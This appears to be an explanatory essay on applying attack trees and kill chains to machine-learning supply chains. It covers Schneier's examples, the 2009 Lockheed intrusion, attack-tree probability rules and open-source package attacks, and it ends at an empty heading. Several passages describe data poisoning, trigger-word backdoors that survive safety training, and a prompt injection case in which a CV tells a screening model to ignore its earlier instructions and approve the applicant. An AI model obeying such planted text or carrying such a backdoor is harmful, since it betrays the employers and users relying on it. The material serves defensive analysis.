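# Attack trees and kill chains applied to machine-learning supply chains

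## What are attack trees and kill chains, and what is a machine-learning supply chain?

Information-security analysts use attack trees and kill chains to set out how an adversary could reach a goal and where a defender could prevent it. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it broken down below. A kill chain is a model of an attack as an ordered series of stages, each of which a defender may detect or stop. Both methods were developed for conventional targets such as safes, email programs and company networks. Analysts now also apply them to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. A machine-learning supply chain is everything that a deployed model depends on: data, code packages, pretrained models, fine-tuning, hosting and the interfaces through which people use it.

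### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. The four branches are picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Each branch is a subgoal and may divide again. For example, an attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner through bribery, threats or eavesdropping. The branches end in leaves, which are actions that the analyst does not break down further.

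An attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, as with the four ways into the safe, but all of the branches below an AND node. Eavesdropping, for instance, works only if the attacker listens in on a conversation and the owner says the combination.

Once the tree exists, the analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. In the simplest version, the values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With the values Schneier chose for illustration, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner.

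An analyst can also assign a cost to each leaf. An OR node then takes the cost of its cheapest branch, since a sensible attacker would choose that one, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs, since the attacker has to pay for all of them. If the contents of the safe are worth only $100,000, its owner can disregard any attack that costs more.

Assigning costs to attacks lets defenders compare countermeasures before paying for them. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the safe's combination. If a higher salary raised the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost at the root would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would switch to the next cheapest attack, presumably hiring thugs to threaten that person. The raise would therefore add $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, and an analysis of bribery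 alone would overstate that benefit by half.

Schneier drew a second tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. It shows that the choice between a 1,024-bit and a 2,048-bit encryption key, which PGP's users argued over, hardly matters, because an attacker can record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's disk, and both are far easier than breaking the key. The relevant branches also depend on who is attacking. A defender can usually leave out blackmail if the expected attackers are bored graduate students, but not if they are organised criminals.

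An attack tree can be a branch of a larger one. The PGP tree, for example, fits into a tree for reading a message sent between two computers, and whoever draws the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the smaller one. This is useful for analysing a supply chain, where each firm builds on components that others made and that it only partly understands. However, any error in the borrowed value carries over into the larger tree.

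Schneier admitted from the outset that an analyst building an attack tree may forget an attack. He suggested giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this, possibly for months. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, a textbook for software designers, was less optimistic. An analyst may never think of pouring liquid nitrogen on the safe and hitting it with a hammer, and because nobody knows how many branches a node should have, nobody can tell when the tree is complete. Shostack also found that attack trees represent sequence inconsistently. In one of his examples, modelled on published trees for attacks on elections, the attacker must gather knowledge and then gain inside access before attacking the voting equipment. A plain AND node shows that all three steps are necessary but not their order.

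### Kill chains and the ATT&CK catalogue

The order of the steps is the most important feature of a kill chain. The term comes from the United States military, whose targeting doctrine has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls them a chain because a failure at any one interrupts the whole process. In 2011, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, by the Lockheed Martin analysts Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, applied the idea to network defence. In their version the intruder has to complete every step, so the defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them.

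Their intrusion kill chain has seven stages. The table matches each stage to part of an attempted intrusion that Lockheed Martin's response team detected on 3 March 2009, and lists one defence that the three analysts proposed for it. The attempt was a fairly ordinary case of espionage by email.

| Stage | What the intruder does | The attempt of 3 March 2009 | A defence at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
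| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Chose five recipients and copied a genuine PDF from the website of an aeronautics institute | Analysis of visits to the organisation's website |
| Weaponisation | Joins a remote-access program to an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw | Packed both into a PDF, along with the genuine document | Network intrusion detection |
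| Delivery | Sends the result to the target | Emailed the PDF in the name of someone who really worked at the institute | A vigilant user |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code on the victim's machine | Relied on a flaw that Adobe had documented on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March | A software patch |
| Installation | Places the remote-access program on the machine | The PDF would write the program to disk and show the reader the genuine document | Antivirus software |
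| Command and control | Opens a channel to the intruder's own server | The program would report to an outside server through valid web requests | A firewall rule |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | None, because the defences held | An audit log |

A second email arrived the next day. Its subject and attachment were new, but the defenders blocked it because it reused the first email's sender address, exploit and remote-access program. A third email came on 23 March with a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders, so no patch existed. The defenders still stopped the attack because the intruders had connected through the same internet address as in the second attempt and had reused the same remote-access program.

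Hutchins and his colleagues concluded from cases like this that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, which is their best-known claim, and that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. The March 2009 attempts illustrate how a defender can fail to stop an attack at one stage and still stop it at another. But the defending company selected these three successes from its own files, so they provide little evidence of how often the approach fails. The claim also came with the condition that defenders put countermeasures in place faster than the adversary changes its methods.

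A kill chain with seven stages is too coarse for much daily work, because a stage such as "installation" covers many different things an intruder may do to a computer. In 2013 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, began to collect these details in a catalogue called ATT&CK, at first only for attacks on companies' Windows networks. The catalogue groups its entries into tactics, which are an intruder's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, copying passwords out of a computer's memory is a technique under the tactic of obtaining credentials. The material comes mainly from public reports of real incidents. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version of 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone.

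MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the ATT&CK catalogue and the kill chain as complementary, but ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, unlike the kill chain's stages. A single intrusion need not include every tactic, because intruders change their aims as they go along. Blocking one tactic therefore may not stop an intruder, who may not need it. MITRE also revises the tactics. Its *Updates* (2026) explains that the April 2026 release split the tactic of evading defences into two, one for stealth and one for impairing the defences themselves. MITRE keeps a related catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

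### The machine-learning supply chain

Someone who buys ordinary software depends on the people who wrote it and on the packages they used. Machine learning adds further dependencies. In a 2022 paper, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) urged organisations to treat data as a critical component of the supply chain, and observed that many outsource data collection, model training or both. Guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) with agencies from seven other countries lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services as the things to secure. Hardware carries mostly the same risks as in any other computer system. The rest is easiest to follow in the order in which a model is built and deployed: training data, model artefacts and code packages, fine-tuning, and the deployed interface.

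**Training data.** Developers of large language models gather text from across the web, more than any staff could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. It also notes that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind such a model. Some datasets are only lists of links to files on other people's servers, so an attacker who buys one of the listed web addresses can change what later downloaders receive.

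An adversary who controls some of this material can attempt data poisoning, which means altering a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The result may be a model that performs worse in general, or one that gives wrong answers to a few chosen questions. It may also be a backdoor: learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a small square of white pixels. On other pictures it works as it should, so an ordinary test of accuracy is unlikely to reveal anything. (Network defenders use the same word for a hidden remote-access program like the one in the 2009 emails. In machine learning there need be no program at all, only a habit that the model has acquired.)

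Dataset publishers can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that downloaders can check their copy against it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that this check confirms that the copy matches what the publisher released but cannot reveal changes made before publication.

**Model artefacts and code packages.** Many organisations start from a model trained by someone else. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest platform for sharing such models, counted more than 2 million public models, over 500,000 public datasets and 13 million users on its site in 2025. Organisations download model artefacts, which are files that carry or configure a model. These include the weights (the numbers that training has set), adapters (small sets of additional weights), templates that arrange the input, and code that loads the model. Organisations also depend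 on the code packages that any machine-learning project needs. The uploader of each file, the platform, and the maintainers of each package control these components.

An attacker can use the supply chain to carry out an ordinary break-in or to influence the model's behaviour. A break-in is possible because some model file formats can contain executable code, which runs when the user loads the file. A tampered package can also run code when the user installs it. The Australian guidance mentions a compromised AI library that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on its users' machines in 2024. To influence the model's behaviour, an attacker can, for example, supply weights that already contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues stress that nobody can yet audit the weights of a large model the way an analyst can read a suspicious package's source code line by line. A scanner that looks for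 malicious code will also miss harmful behaviour that is encoded only in the weights.

Developers usually **fine-tune** a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to suit it to a task or make it decline harmful requests. This may be done by the model's original developer, a company that has downloaded the model, or a customer who sends examples to a hosting service and never handles the weights. The examples and quality judgements often come from large numbers of paid or volunteer contributors, so control is again spread among people who do not know one another.

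Poisoned examples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, just as they can earlier. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which corrupted human feedback trains a language model to comply with any request that contains a secret word. An adversary with access to the fine-tuning process can also train the model directly to stop refusing requests. Researchers have shown that backdoors in a pretrained model can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a firm that fine-tunes with clean data may still deliver a model with a backdoor that someone else planted earlier.

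The last stage of the supply chain is the deployed interface, where people use the model through a chatbot, a search assistant or an agent, which is a program that lets a model choose actions and carry them out with software tools. The company that builds the application writes the standing instructions and decides which tools and documents the model can reach. Users write the requests. If the application reads web pages, emails or uploaded files, whoever wrote them also supplies part of the input, and may be a stranger to both the company and the user.

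This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a company that uses a language model to sort job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Prompt injection can do more harm with an email assistant or an agent, because the attacker may gain access to whatever the model can access, including the user's private messages. Even an adversary with only a user's access can query the model to extract parts of its training data or to copy the model itself.

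The company responsible for the finished application therefore directly controls only some of the last part. Hutchins and colleagues wrote for an enterprise that could match its own defences to each stage of an intrusion into its network. In a machine-learning supply chain, different organisations run the defences at different points, and a weakness in a widely used model passes to everyone who builds on it.

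### Steps and rates

Most entries in an analyst's records of a conventional intrusion are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the attachment reached the inbox and whether the machine had Adobe's patch. Luck may still play a part, so Schneier let a node carry a probability of success. But a patch that properly closes a flaw defeats the exploit on every patched machine, and the defender can then remove that leaf from the attack tree.

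This is seldom possible with a learned model. Researchers who test an attack on a model typically run it many times and report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produces the intended behaviour. Defences lower the rate, often without any assurance that it has reached zero. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this point by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands apart, but a language model doesn't separate them because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not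 SQL injection* advises organisations to manage it as a residual risk that no product will remove.

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and hidden instructions that used to work in 60 trials out of 100 now work in 5. An attack tree with Schneier's simplest markings, which label each leaf possible or impossible, would not show this large improvement because the attack is still possible. A defender using a kill chain might mark the stage as blocked, and would be wrong one time in twenty. Writing 0.05 beside the leaf helps only if the figure stays roughly the same when the attacker rewords the instructions or tries again, and if it can be combined with the figures for other steps that may depend on the same model. How far can methods that divide an attack into discrete, separately defended steps guide the defence of a system that fails some of the time?

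## What do the two methods assume about the steps of an attack?

The numbers on the leaves of an attack tree are useful mainly because an analyst can combine them. The rules for combining them are simple, but they give correct results only if attacks behave in certain ways. The kill chain involves almost no arithmetic, yet its defensive advice depends on similar conditions.

### Attack trees in formal terms

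Schneier introduced attack trees through examples. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) formally defines an attack tree as a finite set of nodes, each with a type and a list of children. The connections between the nodes form a rooted directed acyclic graph. Each connection runs from a parent to a child, no downward path returns to the same node, and exactly one node, the root, has no parent and represents the attacker's goal. Nodes without children are leaves, and every other node has a gate, which is OR, AND or SAND (short for "sequential AND"). An attack tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense, because two parents may share a child.

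In this formalism, an attack is the set of leaves that the attacker carries out. A structure function determines which nodes the attack achieves. In a tree with only AND and OR gates, the function assigns 1 to each leaf in the attack and 0 to every other leaf, then combines these values at the gates as Schneier did with "possible" and "impossible".

The attack succeeds if the root has the value 1. In one of Budde and Stoelinga's examples, the goal is to obtain someone's PIN. The attacker can either steal the victim's notebook or mount a cryptographic attack, which requires both intercepting transactions and exploiting weak encryption. A minimal attack is a successful attack that would fail if the attacker left out any step. This tree has two, the theft alone and the two cryptographic steps together.

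These two sets describe the whole tree because, in an attack tree, adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail. This simplifies real attacks, where an unnecessary step could alert the victim.

The SAND gate addresses the ordering problem that Shostack found in plain AND nodes. Its children must succeed from left to right, each finishing before the next begins. Budde and Stoelinga give the example of a pickpocket who relies on luck. The thief must already be walking beside the victim when a traffic accident happens; an earlier accident does not help. With SAND gates, an attack includes both its steps and a record of which steps must precede others. The formalism assumes that a step, once started, runs to completion, and it rules out circular orders. An analyst would have to draw an intruder's return to an earlier activity as a new leaf.

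An analyst can calculate other metrics in the same way as Schneier's costs, by changing the rules at the gates.

| Metric | At an OR gate | At an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | Smallest value | Sum |
| Minimum time, steps in sequence | Smallest value | Sum |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | Smallest value | Largest value |
| Minimum skill | Smallest value | Largest value |
| Maximum damage | Largest value | Sum |
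| Probability of the likeliest attack | Largest value | Product |

In the PIN example, Budde and Stoelinga assign a probability of 0.07 to the theft, 0.95 to interception and 0.01 to weak encryption. The cryptographic attack then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the root takes the larger of the two probabilities, 0.07.

This is the probability of success for an attacker who picks the best route and tries no other. A defender may care more about the probability that at least one route works. Engineers calculate that figure in fault trees, the older diagrams for accidental failures on which attack trees are modelled. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that an OR gate in a fault tree adds its children's probabilities and subtracts their overlap. For the PIN, this gives about 0.079. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018),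 in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, describe plain addition as the usual rule, although it is exact only if the two routes can never both succeed.

The choice of rule hardly matters when the probabilities are this small, but for two independent routes with a probability of 0.5 each, the three rules give 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A probability at the root is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which rule produced it.

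### Independence and shared steps

The product rule at an AND gate requires the steps to be independent. In general, the probability that two steps both succeed is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given that the first has succeeded*. The product rule uses the second step's ordinary probability instead.

Suppose an attack requires two steps, each with a 0.1 probability of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they have a common cause, such as a single weakness that allows both, the second may succeed whenever the first does. In that case the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.1, and the second step gives the defender no extra protection.

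Weaker dependence also matters. Suppose 4 systems in 100 have a flaw that makes both steps succeed, and in the other 96 each step succeeds independently with a probability of 0.0625. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.1, so testing the steps separately would not reveal the dependence. But the whole attack succeeds with a probability of about 0.044, more than four times the 0.01 expected if the steps were independent.

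At an OR gate, by contrast, a common cause lowers the probability of success. If either of two steps is enough and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.19 if they are independent but only 0.1 if they always succeed or fail together. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence may therefore underestimate the probability of success at AND gates and overestimate it at OR gates.

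A second problem arises when the same leaf appears on more than one path. For example, the three steps in the tree (a AND b) OR (a AND c) might be independent and each have a probability of 0.5. An analyst working upwards would give each AND node 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the OR node 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. That calculation treats the two paths as independent, but both fail if a fails. The attack requires a and at least one of b and c, so the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

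The same procedure can also underestimate the probability. For (a OR b) AND (b OR c), it gives 0.5625, while the true figure is 0.625.

A general formula in Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, avoids this mistake by going through the successful attacks one at a time. Writing p(x) for the probability of leaf x, it is:

P(goal) = Σ over successful attacks A of [ Π p(x) for x in A ] × [ Π (1 − p(x)) for x not in A ]

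In the first example, the successful attacks are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. Each has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, for a total of 0.375. The formula corrects for the shared leaf but still multiplies the probabilities of different leaves, so it also requires those leaves to be independent.

Shared steps also affect costs. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describe an attacker who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to enter an office. A forged badge costs $100 and works at either barrier. The attacker could instead distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. An analyst working up the tree picks the cheaper option at each barrier and gets a total of $110. But if the same badge opens both, the cheapest attack costs $100.

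Both answers follow from published rules for reading attack trees. Under the first rule, the attacker must forge the badge separately for each barrier, while under the second the attacker can reuse it. The difference is only $10, but it changes which attack is cheapest, and so whether the defender should worry first about the badges or the guard.

Computers can handle shared leaves, but the analysis can take much longer. When no node has more than one parent, the time to work up the tree grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Budde and Stoelinga proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a graph with shared nodes is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm first converts the graph into a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the leaves. For the first example above, the first question is whether a succeeded. If it did not, the attack has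 failed, and b and c no longer matter. The diagram is usually compact but can grow exponentially with the number of leaves.

If two leaves with different names rely on the same weakness, the tree contains nothing to connect them, and no algorithm can correct for a dependence that the analyst has not recorded. Some extensions can represent such links, including the conversion of attack trees into Bayesian networks, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) surveys. Repeated attempts at the same step raise a further difficulty, because each may or may not be independent of the last.

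It is still normal to assume that the steps of an attack are independent. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating a system's security, treats the leaves as independent attacker actions and turns likelihoods of "low", "moderate" and "high" into probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Under the product rule, an attack that needs four moderately likely steps gets a probability of 0.0625, lower than the 0.1 for a single unlikely step. This ranking might be right, but it depends as much on the independence assumption and the choice of 0.5 as on anything known about the system.

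### The kill chain's defensive logic

In attack-tree notation, the intrusion kill chain is a single SAND gate with seven leaves, one for each stage. It has no OR gates, so its only minimal attack includes every stage. Hutchins and colleagues' claim that one mitigation breaks the chain follows from this structure.

Blocking one step may not stop an attacker who has alternatives. Preventing the interception of transactions, for example, does not stop a thief from stealing the notebook with the PIN. To block every attack in a tree, the defender has to block every branch below an OR node but only one branch below an AND node. The kill chain is encouraging for defenders partly because its diagram contains no OR nodes.

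Hutchins and colleagues also used the order of the stages to reason backwards. If defenders detect an intrusion at a late stage, such as when a program contacts the intruder's server, they can assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. They should then reconstruct those stages, because they cannot block the next attack on arrival without knowing how this one arrived. If defenders stop an attack early, for example by blocking an email, they should examine the email to find out what it would have done, in case a later attack gets past the defence that worked this time.

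Both exercises produce indicators, pieces of information that objectively describe an intrusion. An indicator may be a single item such as an internet address, a value computed from a file, or a pattern of behaviour. Indicators are useful because intruders reuse tools and servers to save money. Once defenders can recognise the reused parts, an intruder must replace all of them to return undetected. Hutchins and colleagues did not measure what this would cost, and left modelling intruders' costs and benefits to future research.

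Three intrusion attempts from one campaign over seven months illustrate the process. In December, the defenders detect the weaponisation and block the delivery. When they study the blocked attack, they find a new exploit against which they had no defence. The intruders use the same exploit again in March, but with a different weaponisation technique and delivery infrastructure, so the defences that worked in December no longer do. The attempt still fails because the defenders have used what they learned in December to update their other defences. By June they can detect and mitigate attacks at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

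The example shows why a defender should study failed attacks. If the defenders had just deleted the December attack, they would have learned nothing about the exploit before it returned. But a record like this can include only the attempts somebody noticed. It would look the same if intruders had succeeded in April with new tools and left no recognisable trace.

The value of layered defences also depends on how independently the layers fail, although Hutchins and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the stages. A second layer is useful only to the extent that it works when the first has failed. In the March attempt it did, because the intruders had changed their delivery but not their exploit. If a single change had defeated both layers, the defenders would have been no better off than with one.

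### Six assumptions

Between them, the rules for attack trees and the advice that comes with kill chains depend on the following assumptions:

1. Each step either succeeds or fails.
2. Steps are independent of one another unless the analyst has drawn a connection between them.
3. Stopping one necessary step stops the whole path.
4. Analysts can estimate a value for each leaf and reuse it later or in another tree.
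5. The traces of an attack lead back to its earlier steps.
6. The list of routes is complete enough for a defender to act on.

Attack trees depend most on assumptions about the leaf values and the list of routes. Kill chains depend most on the assumption that defenders can stop a path at one step and trace it back from another. Security specialists had criticized several of these assumptions before anyone applied the two methods to machine learning.

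### Criticism from within security

**Leaf values.** Buldas and colleagues report that small attack steps are often harder to estimate than larger ones, although analysts break attacks down partly because they expect small steps to be easier. A bank may have statistics on card skimming, in which criminals copy cards at a cash machine, but not on the particular kind that uses audio technology. An analyst may therefore have figures for a node in the middle of the tree but not for the leaves below it. Sometimes the available figures contradict one another.

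Buldas and colleagues' solution is to treat the tree as a set of equations, one for each gate. The analyst adds whatever else is known, including comparisons such as "skimming is more common than physical attacks on cardholders". A program then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. If there are none, it can either identify a smallest set of conditions that conflict or, when the conditions are inequalities, find the values that come closest to meeting them. Buldas and colleagues tested the approach in a case study of cash machines.

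They argue that any consistent set of values is better than none, because it lets the analyst start comparing countermeasures. That seems too generous, since consistent values can still be wrong. Suppose a bank knows that the probability of thieves obtaining both a customer's card and PIN is 0.02, and that the probability of them obtaining the card is 0.1. The product rule, which assumes the two steps are independent, gives a probability of 0.2 for obtaining the PIN. But if thieves usually watch for the PIN first and then steal that customer's card, the steps are not independent and the figure is unreliable.

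Schneier expected analysts to overlook some attacks. He also wrote that leaf values would change as attacks became easier and as analysts obtained better information, and that the analyst should then recalculate the tree. On this view, an old value or a missing branch is a reason to update the tree. Keeping up to date is harder for a firm that borrows the root value from someone else's tree, because it may not know when that value has gone out of date.

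*An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic problem that the formal definition of an attack tree leaves open what a node represents. In one published tree about compromising an industrial control system, some nodes are events, others are conditions such as "Unavailable Network", and one is simply "Database". The tree labels "Database" as a sufficient attack without specifying what the attacker would do to it. AND gates are also ambiguous, because the children may be parts of the parent event or causes of it.

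The definition also gives analysts little help in dividing a goal into steps. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that two people who separately drew a tree for the same situation would produce completely different ones, but they did not test this. If they are right, the value at the root depends partly on who drew the tree, and a second analyst's tree may contain routes that the first one lacks.

One remedy is to match the nodes to an existing catalogue such as ATT&CK. Oliveira and colleagues think this helps but carries over the catalogue's ambiguities. They would prefer analysts to describe the attackers, assets and weaknesses in a more precise language and generate the tree from that description. They also acknowledge that the present vagueness is useful because the same algorithm can calculate cost, time or probability regardless of what the nodes mean.

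**Skipped stages.** The most direct objection to the kill chain is that intruders can skip stages. In *The Unified Kill Chain*, Pols reports that case studies contradict the traditional models' central assumption that attackers must complete every stage. An attacker who skips a stage also bypasses the defences there. Pols therefore advises defenders to concentrate on the stages that occur most often or that an attack path requires, and not simply on the earliest ones.

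Preventing a necessary step still prevents the attack. But the case studies show that some of the seven stages are not necessary, and defenders have to study attacks to find out which. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defences at every stage, which offers some protection against attackers who skip stages, but they also considered it essential to move detection towards the earlier stages. An intruder who enters by another route may never encounter those early defences.

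According to Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák's *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022), Pols's replacement has 18 phases and covers movement through the network as well as entry into it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) prefers ATT&CK, describing the kill chain as an idealised account that attackers do not always follow and too general to connect easily to particular defences. ATT&CK is more realistic, but because it has no fixed order of tactics, a defender who detects one tactic can no longer infer which others have already succeeded.

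**Insiders and attacks without malware.** The kill chain's seven stages suit an outsider who sends malicious software into a network. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) objected that they miss employees who misuse their access and intruders who log in remotely without malware. Six of the stages cover only the break-in, which may be quick, while the seventh has to cover months of activity and thousands of small steps inside the network. Engel, who founded a company that specialises in analysing network behaviour, recommended concentrating on the last stage.

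Part of this criticism goes too far. Engel considered the first three stages, including delivery, to be outside the defenders' control, but Lockheed Martin's team stopped real attacks at delivery. Hutchins and colleagues also recognised that an intruder may exploit a person instead of a software flaw. But the objection about insiders has wide support. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy, who said in a talk about insider threats at the FBI that the model is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who already has access to the files may not need to deliver, exploit or install anything.

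The usual response has been to write another chain. Malone proposed an expanded version, and *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) mentions an "internal" kill chain for disloyal employees. Dark Reading's *Reactive or Proactive?* recommends keeping the principle and adapting the stages to the threat. The idea is older than the criticism, since Hutchins and colleagues themselves cited two 2009 studies that had applied staged models to insiders. Separate chains fit the facts better, but they require a defender to have thought of each kind of attacker in advance, so it matters more that the list is complete.

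Some supporters of the kill chain think the list can be made nearly complete. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, a Substack essay, estimates that only 1,000 to 1,500 distinct adversary playbooks are in use at any time. It concludes that an organisation could install defences against each of them at every stage. Even if the estimate is right, those defences would rely on known techniques, so the argument applies only to attackers who reuse them.

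Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, found that people who use the kill chain understand it more loosely. Muller observed and interviewed security professionals in several countries between 2018 and 2023. The head of one European emergency response team described the chain as "a way of thinking" and not just a model. Muller argues that ATT&CK and the later chains all kept its logic of matching attackers' behaviour to defensive measures, and that practitioners treat these frameworks as complementary. If the chain is a way of thinking, attacks that skip stages are not a serious problem for it. But a defender who understands it this way cannot also assume that one mitigation will stop an attack, because that is true only if the intruder needs every stage.

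## How well do they map attacks on packages, model files and repositories?

Attack trees and kill chains should map attacks on code packages better than attacks on any other part of the machine-learning supply chain. A tampered package is ordinary malicious software that is either on a computer or not, and once somebody identifies the bad version, everyone else can recognise and remove it. Open-source packages have also been attacked for long enough that researchers have built attack trees from real cases.

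### An attack tree for open-source software

Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) drew a large attack tree in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*. Its root is the attacker's goal of getting malicious code into an open-source project so that other people download and run it. The attacker can publish a new malicious package, give a malicious package a name that people will confuse with that of a legitimate one, or subvert a legitimate package. Most of the tree covers the last option, which an attacker can carry out by interfering with the source code, the build (the process that turns source code into an installable package) or distribution.

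To find the branches, the researchers searched four digital libraries, reduced 1,171 results to 99 relevant works, and found 84 more by following citations. They also read blogs and incident reports. They started from an earlier tree with 19 attack vectors, or ways of inserting the code. Their tree has 107 vectors, supported by 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities, and they matched 33 safeguards to its branches.

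Seventeen experts in supply-chain security then assessed the tree. Before seeing all of it, they sorted attack vectors under its main branches, and 234 of their 311 placements (75%) matched the researchers' own. This is weak evidence against Oliveira and colleagues' suspicion that two analysts would draw completely different trees, since the experts didn't choose the main branches themselves.

Twelve of the 17 experts agreed that the tree was complete. However, Ladisa and colleagues had invited people whose work they used to build it, so some of the experts may have been checking a list that included their own ideas. Fifteen found the tree useful for understanding where software is exposed to attack, but only five found it useful for understanding attackers' costs and benefits. The tree's leaves have no costs attached, so it does not support the comparison of countermeasures that Schneier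 wanted from attack trees.

A separate survey of 134 developers found that 90% knew about packages written from scratch to be malicious, but only 64% knew about attacks on the build. For every main kind of attack except new malicious packages, most did not know whether they had any protection. An analyst may therefore find nobody who knows whether a leaf of the attack tree is defended.

A year later, Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, enlarged the tree to 117 vectors, drawing on 370 sources, and declined to claim that it was complete. The history of attacks that use confusable package names supports their caution. They think this is now probably the most common method, but the earliest such attack they found dates from 2017 and the only earlier discussion they found was a master's thesis from 2016, so an analyst working from published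 sources in 2015 would probably have left it out.

The tree also departs from the formal definition of an attack tree. It has no AND nodes, because a taxonomy has to assign each incident to exactly one class. It also contains a loop, which the formal definition rules out. An attacker can compromise a maintainer's computer through a malicious open-source component, and Ladisa and colleagues represent this with a reference back to the root. Anyone calculating a probability at the root would first have to decide how many times to follow the loop.

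### From a dependency tree to an attack tree

Most software projects already have a dependency tree, which resembles an attack tree. The project's main package is at the root, the packages it uses are directly below, their own dependencies are below them, and so on. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (Budde, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) gives a rule for converting a dependency tree into an attack tree. A package with no dependencies becomes a leaf, which represents an exploit of that package's own code. Any other package becomes an OR node, with one leaf for its own code and one branch for each direct dependency. The rule uses OR nodes because a single vulnerable dependency may be enough to compromise the project.

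Two analysts who apply this rule to the same project will get the same tree, which is rarely true of trees drawn by hand. Packages also have a public record of past vulnerabilities, so analysts can base the leaf values on data. Budde and colleagues used 1,255 vulnerabilities in 768 Java libraries. Serious vulnerabilities are too rare in any one library to support an estimate, so they grouped the libraries by size and by whether they were likely to be exposed to the internet. For each group, they estimated how the chance of a disclosure changes with time after a version's release.

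Their main example is Jira, a popular program for tracking software bugs, and the branch of its dependency tree that contains a package called xstream. On 25 June 2021, the estimated probability that someone would disclose a serious vulnerability in that branch within 45 days was 0.096. A month later it was 0.158. Most of the increase came from xstream, which rose from 0.032 to 0.070, and from a package called mxparser, which rose from 0.055 to 0.084. If the two are independent, the later probability that at least one of them has a disclosure is:

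1 − (1 − 0.070) × (1 − 0.084) ≈ 0.148

The remaining packages account for the rest. In August, a serious vulnerability did become public in the version of xstream that Jira was using, and an update would have avoided it. Budde and colleagues chose this single case to motivate the method, so it shows how a forecast could be used but not how often it would be right.

The figures also concern accidental flaws, and the past rate of such flaws does little to predict which packages attackers will target. Attackers who insert malicious code often choose a package because it is popular or its maintainers are careless. For deliberate attacks, the converted tree is more useful for showing which packages a project relies on and which single package could compromise many others.

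### Three attacks on machine-learning packages

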